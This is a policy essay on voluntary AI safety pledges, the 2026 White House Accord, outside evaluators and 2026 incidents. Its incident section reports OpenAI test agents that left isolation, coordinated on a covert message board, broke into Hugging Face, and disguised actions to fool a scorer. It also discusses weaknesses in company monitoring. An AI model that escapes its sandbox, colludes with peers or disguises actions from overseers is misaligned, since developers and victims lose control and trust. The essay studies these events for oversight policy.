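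The studies of Responsible Care also suggest that voluntary rules would do more to reduce AI failures that cost the developer money than to reduce harm that falls mostly on outsiders. In the chemical industry, a plant explosion is an example of the first and pollution is an example of the second.

### Where the comparisons fail

Aircraft were already flying and crashing when governments first regulated them. The United States passed its first federal law on aircraft safety in 1926, more than 22 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Officials could examine wreckage and write rules against failures that had killed people. Amodei wants rules against disasters that no AI has yet caused, and Huang complains that a regulator would have much less idea what to test for. But waiting for a similar record would mean accepting AI disasters first, and those could kill many more people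 than an aircraft crash.

Cars are an odd example for anyone who wants approval before release, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The government can test the vehicles later and order recalls. This is regulation by law, but companies do not have to wait for approval, which might appeal to Sacks. However, it depends on recalls, and a model cannot be recalled once its weights are published.

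A trial can measure whether a medicine helps or harms patients who take it for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has no such list of uses to test. Drug regulation also followed visible deaths. In 1938, after a poisonous solvent in one product killed more than 100 people, the United States passed a law requiring companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it.

Bank examiners can check a bank's loans against its actual losses and its capital. No comparable figures exist for the danger a model poses, so an evaluator inside an AI company has to rely much more on judgment, which the company can dispute more easily than a number.

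Nuclear material is scarce, heavy and detectable, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that comparing AI to nuclear material therefore encourages false hopes of stopping AI's spread. The chips that train frontier models are more like nuclear material, since they are physical objects that come from very few suppliers.

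INPO also had time to act. More than three years passed between its first reports on Peach Bottom and the departure of the utility's executives. The reactors' design hardly changed in that time, whereas a frontier AI developer would have replaced its model several times.

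## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have made safety pledges to governments since July 2023. Researchers have scored two rounds of these pledges, and the scores reflect the companies as they were in 2024 and 2025. The White House Accord of September 2026 is too recent to have been scored, but its signatories have set deadlines, and two signatories have given outside evaluators access.

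### The 2023 pledges to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
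- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- do research on risks to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change

At first the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign and have almost no obligations. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

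Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

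The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already matched the promises better than the second group's did.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none scored more than two out of three. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits these scores. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. This is surprising because companies have to publicize a reward for it to work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

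The best result, 92% for labeling audio and images, overstates compliance because half the companies made no models of that kind, and most of these received the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the highest score for any promise. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company would do that anyway to attract customers. The study therefore cannot show how much the pledges changed what companies did.

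### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. By late 2025, twelve had done so. Six others, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

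Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The companies lost many points for vague wording. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", nobody can show that it broke its word. If it promised to keep the yearly chance that a model helps kill 1,000 people below one in 10,000, outsiders could at least dispute its estimate.

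Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, which matters because the dangers of AI are still emerging.

At Seoul, the companies promised to publish frameworks, not to match the nuclear industry, so low scores do not mean that they broke their promise. Stelling and colleagues also describe their criteria as aspirational. Still, much of the shortfall was avoidable, because a company that combined the best practices from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median.

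The table compares the two sets of scores and lists who later signed the White House Accord.

| Company | 2023 pledges, evidence to December 2024 | Seoul framework, 2025 | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | No |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Yes |
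| Cohere | 43% | 8% | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | Yes |

The eight companies scored in both studies rank in nearly the same order each time, but their scores are much lower in the second study, mostly because its test was harder. The percentages are therefore not rates of compliance, and the 53% figure does not mean that AI companies kept 53% of their promises. The order is more informative, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in both studies.

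### What the scorecards miss

Wang and colleagues would give points to a developer that publishes a description of its security, but none to one that protects its weights equally well and keeps quiet so as not to help thieves. They accept that such secrecy can be legitimate, but at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

A scorecard based on policies has the opposite weakness, because a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also point out that they checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn points for setting a danger threshold far too high or for hiring an auditor without the necessary expertise.

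The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than policies, with 33 indicators in six areas. Its July 2025 edition gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Those grades are well over a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models involved.

The index also relies partly on what companies report about themselves. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government safety institutes and three private laboratories as outside testers of its o3 model. It said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. This answer shows that testing took place, but not how long the testers had or what OpenAI did with their findings.

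Different methods can also reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments were firmer. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both scorecards could still be accurate about what they measured.

A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe, but a low score is better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

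### Companies that rewrote their own rules

A company can change its safety policy when the policy becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, dropped the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments in this way without a clear justification.

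OpenAI did explain its April 2025 policy change, which allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is understandable, since holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer adopted this clause, the least careful of them would in effect lower everyone else's standards.

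Anthropic made a similar argument when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

Amodei later made a similar argument for a law, saying that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors while the danger remains. If this is right, it also explains why such promises do not last. As competition grows, the companies most willing to make them come under pressure to withdraw them, at the time when the promises would matter most.

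Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise their policies. Researchers learn which tests work, and a policy written for the models of 2023 would be a poor guide to those of 2026. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each, so that outsiders can tell an improvement from a loophole.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Nvidia differs from the others because it mainly sells them chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

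Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text of the accord, which sets out four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
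2. **An internal team** with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", though a court can enforce a constitution.

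A company that falsely claimed to be following the accord might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive the public. But Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out of his list of the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 pledges that future ones should be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to check compliance. The accord does better than its predecessor on the first two, because it names specific controls and specific people to run them, and five of its six signatories are frontier developers. It does much worse on the third, because none of its four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors, so a study like Wang and colleagues' would find very little to score.

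### How people received the accord

The signatories and their allies disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's view leaves room for the law he wants, but Sacks's suggests that a law would be unnecessary.

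In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard of self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in the Brookings Institution article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for some way to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. His concern applies to the accord, though he was not writing about it. The auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company can pass even if its controls were designed to do too little.

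Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the "only way" to reduce the harm was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

### Deadlines for the auditors

The White House set up a task force to follow up the accord, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

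| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The order is awkward because a company must hire its auditor up to a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee might also meet before the auditor has found anything, because the audit has no deadline. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports that the "key areas" the controls must monitor are also not fully defined.

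*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways an auditor could check whether a company has kept its commitments. The simplest is to grade the company against its commitments as written, but many are so hard to measure that the grade would depend on the auditor's interpretation. An auditor could instead turn each commitment into specific controls and test those, as auditors already do in finance, or judge how mature the company's processes are.

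The accord's phrase "operating as intended" suggests the second method. Suppose a developer promises to monitor its agents for attempts to hack other systems. The auditor might turn this promise into a specific requirement, such as that the software must alert a human within ten minutes of a suspicious action, then stage 100 such actions and count how many trigger an alert in time. That would be a real test, but at present the company sets the time limit and decides which actions are suspicious.

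### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have gone beyond the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

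Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read the private material and report their conclusions to the public. Anthropic says they must not hold shares in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

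*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic had information removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

OpenAI already let outside laboratories test early versions of its models before release, a practice it dates to GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

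These evaluators have more access than most outsiders have ever had, but they are there only because the companies invited them. Amodei's proposed law would make AI evaluators mandatory, as bank examiners already are.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first major review under the new arrangement, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 20 October. The review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

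METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing non-public examples, it thought the monitoring was weaker than it had looked from outside. These criticisms concern the first layer of the White House Accord, at a company that came first or second in both studies of pledges. They do not show that other developers monitor their models less well, but nobody has published an equally detailed review that would reassure us about them.

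On 5 November METR published two further documents on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set itself as an early warning.

The disagreement was partly about wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's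 public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the speedup was to two, and only an evaluator with access to the private report could have noticed.

In the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since rivals would want details of how to accelerate AI research. But the redactions mean that readers must take METR's word for the result, even though METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

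Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. The contrast suggests that the public will see least where an evaluation touches on a company's competitive advantage, such as the automation of AI research. It is not evidence that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the two exercises covered different subjects.

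Outside review can still change what a company publishes. After an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version to reflect changes METR had discussed.

### The delays of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence that a developer will slow down for safety without a law requiring it comes from the pauses of autumn 2026. By their own accounts, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its 14-day waiting period, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. No pledge required either company to do this. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to stop training, so its policy alone gave less reason to expect a pause.

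Delays like these are hard to verify, though. An outsider can't confirm that a company lost six weeks without knowing when training would otherwise have begun. If the chips were going to arrive late anyway, the company might have lost no time. An embedded evaluator could check by comparing the old schedule with the new one and looking at how the company used its chips in the meantime.

The delays were also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Both companies slowed down amid intense public alarm, just after serious security failures, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they would do in a calmer period with a rival about to overtake them.

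### Pledges as a first draft of law

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that companies can adopt and revise them much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The accord is a good example, since six companies had signed it by the end of September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It calls for the companies to stop their models from hacking other systems. Congress has no comparable record of speed. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI.

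Wang and colleagues mention further advantages of a voluntary scheme, which lets companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, use one set of practices in many countries, and aim at something other than minimizing their legal risk. A company that fears a fine may instead write the vaguest policy its lawyers can defend.

Pledges can also make it easier to legislate, as the Seoul frameworks already have. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, became law about 16 months after the summit. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires frameworks. Legislators could build on an existing idea, and developers that had already published a framework could not claim that writing one was impossible.

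However, a law built this way has the same weaknesses as the pledge. If xAI's final framework had been in force under SB 53, the company could not have violated the thresholds it had deleted. Legislators could instead write the best existing practices into the statute, such as Anthropic's detailed description of who is responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues' figure of 54% suggests how much legislators could require without asking for anything new. They would have to avoid simply imposing one company's practices on its smaller rivals.

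The other danger is that a pledge replaces the law it was supposed to prepare for. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. More than three years later, there is still no federal statute on frontier models, and Trump continues to oppose one. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing, and a legislator who is misled by this has less reason to act. Still, nobody can prove that Congress would have acted sooner without the pledges.

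## What the safety incidents of 2026 show about voluntary control

Two events of 2026 show how AI companies acted, rather than what they pledged, when a model was already dangerous and no American AI statute required them to hold it back. In April, Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using a computer much as a person would.

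### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The main model involved was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release.

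The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal system |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using this message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After the shared system fails, OpenAI opens a security incident; its repairs happen to erase the messages |
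| 8 July | With hacking tests running again, agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login credentials and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to agents that have taken control of a research computing cluster |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the Hugging Face attack |
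| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI linked it to one of its own models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). When Hugging Face went public, it knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but not which model was running them (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). So for about a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face knew more about it than OpenAI did.

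OpenAI could have known much sooner, because a team saw the warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack. But the managers who handled the July outage did not understand how significant those signs were. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a response.

### What METR found

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behavior, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were probably no more than 6% of the total.

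Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had unintentionally included flaws that could not be exploited. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes anyway, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

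The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they were generally inclined to help their peers.

About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else. All the examples they found were small trials meant to fool the scorer, not people. Even so, disguised actions are a problem for any oversight that relies on a developer's logs, whether an auditor the company hired or a government inspector reads them.

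The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the limits of their work. They could not assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and that this affected some judgment calls about drafting and redactions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them.

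According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had called for more. It wanted outsiders to trace such behavior to specific training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators after any sufficiently serious incident. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

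### How OpenAI responded

Within days, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the main model, so that its own researchers could no longer use it. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August, before the September pause. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

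ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses. OpenAI had promised a technical report but at first gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report 36 days after its first announcement.

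OpenAI also now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety policy required the training pause. The policy commits the company to stop development at a "critical" level of danger until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have shown that a model had reached this level, but by 29 July OpenAI had not confirmed this. The uncertainty made little practical difference because OpenAI did pause, but it would matter a great deal if a company decided that its model had not reached the critical level and kept training.

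### An unsafe product or an unsafe test

Supporters of self-governance can point out that OpenAI announced its responsibility the day after discovering it and stopped valuable work, both without a legal order. Nobody was hurt, and even Amodei, who draws an alarming lesson from the episode, described the economic damage as minimal. Supporters can therefore see the episode as an engineering failure that embarrassed the company and led it to improve its engineering, much as Huang would expect.

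Huang says a developer should not ship a product it cannot control, but this rule would not have prevented the break-in, because the harm happened during testing. His advice to test in sealed laboratories is more relevant, but OpenAI thought it was already doing so and described the test environment as "highly isolated" in its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's later experiments show a further problem with relying on the market. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had therefore built effective protection for its customers but left it out of the earlier tests. Customers reward a company for making its product safe, but they can't see how safely it runs its internal tests.

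The missed warnings are the strongest evidence for a law, because information did not get from one team to another despite good intentions. But legal oversight does not guarantee that information will be shared either, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX showed.

Some of the evidence supports both sides. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If so, a law aimed at OpenAI alone would be a mistake, and even the company best known for caution had not avoided such incidents by being careful.

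### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

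The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier AI. It did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

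Some signatories wanted more than the statement requested. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, and compared the coming growth in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Nolan found the statement's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government was already restricting models in unpredictable ways. A signatory could support the statement and still oppose every bill in Congress, since better tools for measuring a slowdown would also help companies keep a voluntary agreement.

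The main argument against a slowdown is the harm it would do. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a long delay could reduce the savings even of people who have never used a chatbot. Companies and policymakers also feared losing ground to China. Huang rejected the premise that competition prevents a company from slowing down on its own.

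Huang's objection has some force because a few people on the list of names could have ordered a delay at their own companies. OpenAI had already paused some training when the statement appeared, but a short pause does not show that a company could wait for long while its rivals went ahead.

### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company gave only selected organizations access to the model, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

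In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's alarm therefore had a basis, although outsiders could judge it only from what the company and its partners chose to publish.

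Mythos is probably the best example that supporters of self-governance have. Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release to protect people who were mostly not its customers. It also acted immediately, and its restriction was more precise than a ban because the organizations most able to fix the flaws could still use the model. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a model of the same class for the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

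Someone who wants a law can accept all of this and still point to what happened at OpenAI. By late July, officials had concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities to the Anthropic models they had restricted. Nolan reports that OpenAI "was forced" to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers. Anthropic had held back Mythos voluntarily, but within four months the government was deciding whether the public could get a model this good at hacking.

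Anthropic also chose which organizations received the early protection, and a small hospital outside the program had no way to appeal. A public authority might also have chosen badly, but it would have been accountable for its choice. Amodei evidently did not think his company's conduct in April proved that self-governance was enough, since two months later he cited Mythos as his reason for wanting binding rules.

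The government's conduct complicates the case for both self-governance and law. Officials acted without a statute written for the purpose, so they did not need a new law to hold back a dangerous model. But Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency, and a developer that cannot find out what will get its model blocked has good reason to prefer a written law.

### Why these cases became public

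Both events are unusual in that outsiders heard about them. A company that holds back a dangerous model has good reason to announce it, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders. The public may not find out if a developer discovers similar abilities in a model and releases it anyway, or if its agents escape and no victim notices. Public cases of deliberate restraint therefore probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

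We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents either. In its November lawsuit, California wrote that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that happened in 1,000 test runs, the rate would be at least 8%, which would be alarming. If it happened in a million, the rate would be at least 0.008%. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know how many runs there were.

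The cases also provide no comparison with a developer under stricter rules. California's transparency law was already in force in April and July, so a skeptic of regulation could count the break-in as a failure of the law as much as of self-governance. A fair test would compare several developers under different rules over several years, all with the same duty to report accidents. Without that shared duty, the strictest jurisdiction could look the most dangerous because its companies reported more.

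### California's suit as a test of existing law

Trump and Huang have argued that existing law can deal with AI companies that cause harm. States began to test that argument within weeks. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened its own investigation later that month.

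Hacking law may not apply, although it seems the obvious choice. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the offense requires knowingly breaking in. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but it did not tell them to hack Hugging Face.

California took a different route and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are not specific to AI. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control of its experiments, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

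If California wins, Huang will have a good example of existing law at work, but the remedy might look a lot like regulation. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of testing without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If a court ordered OpenAI to provide them, a judge would be setting safety rules for one company, and the order would only serve as a warning to its rivals. If California loses because the old statutes do not cover this kind of harm, supporters of new legislation could point Congress to a specific gap.

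The suit has already shown how hard it is to get information after an accident. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and would not describe all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI can contest these allegations. Yet the figure of more than 80 losses of control came out through the state's inquiry. It is much larger than the "small number of cases" of improper account access that OpenAI mentioned in July, though the two counts may not measure the same thing.

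A trial could also settle how OpenAI learned of the break-in. OpenAI's August report says the company discovered it through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

### What other rules would have changed

A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, like California's, would not have made OpenAI announce the break-in any sooner, because the company disclosed it a day after understanding what had happened. It is also doubtful that the state's definition covers the case. Nobody died, and although some agents disguised their actions, the investigators found that the agents meant to deceive a scoring program. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

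A duty to report near misses might have helped much more. If the law had required companies to report unauthorized internet access by an agent, OpenAI would have had to file a report with the state by about mid-June, nearly four weeks before the attack. Even if an official had done nothing with it, writing the report would have forced someone at OpenAI to decide what the late-May observations meant and to tell the company's lawyers. The managers who restarted the tests in July might then have known about those observations.

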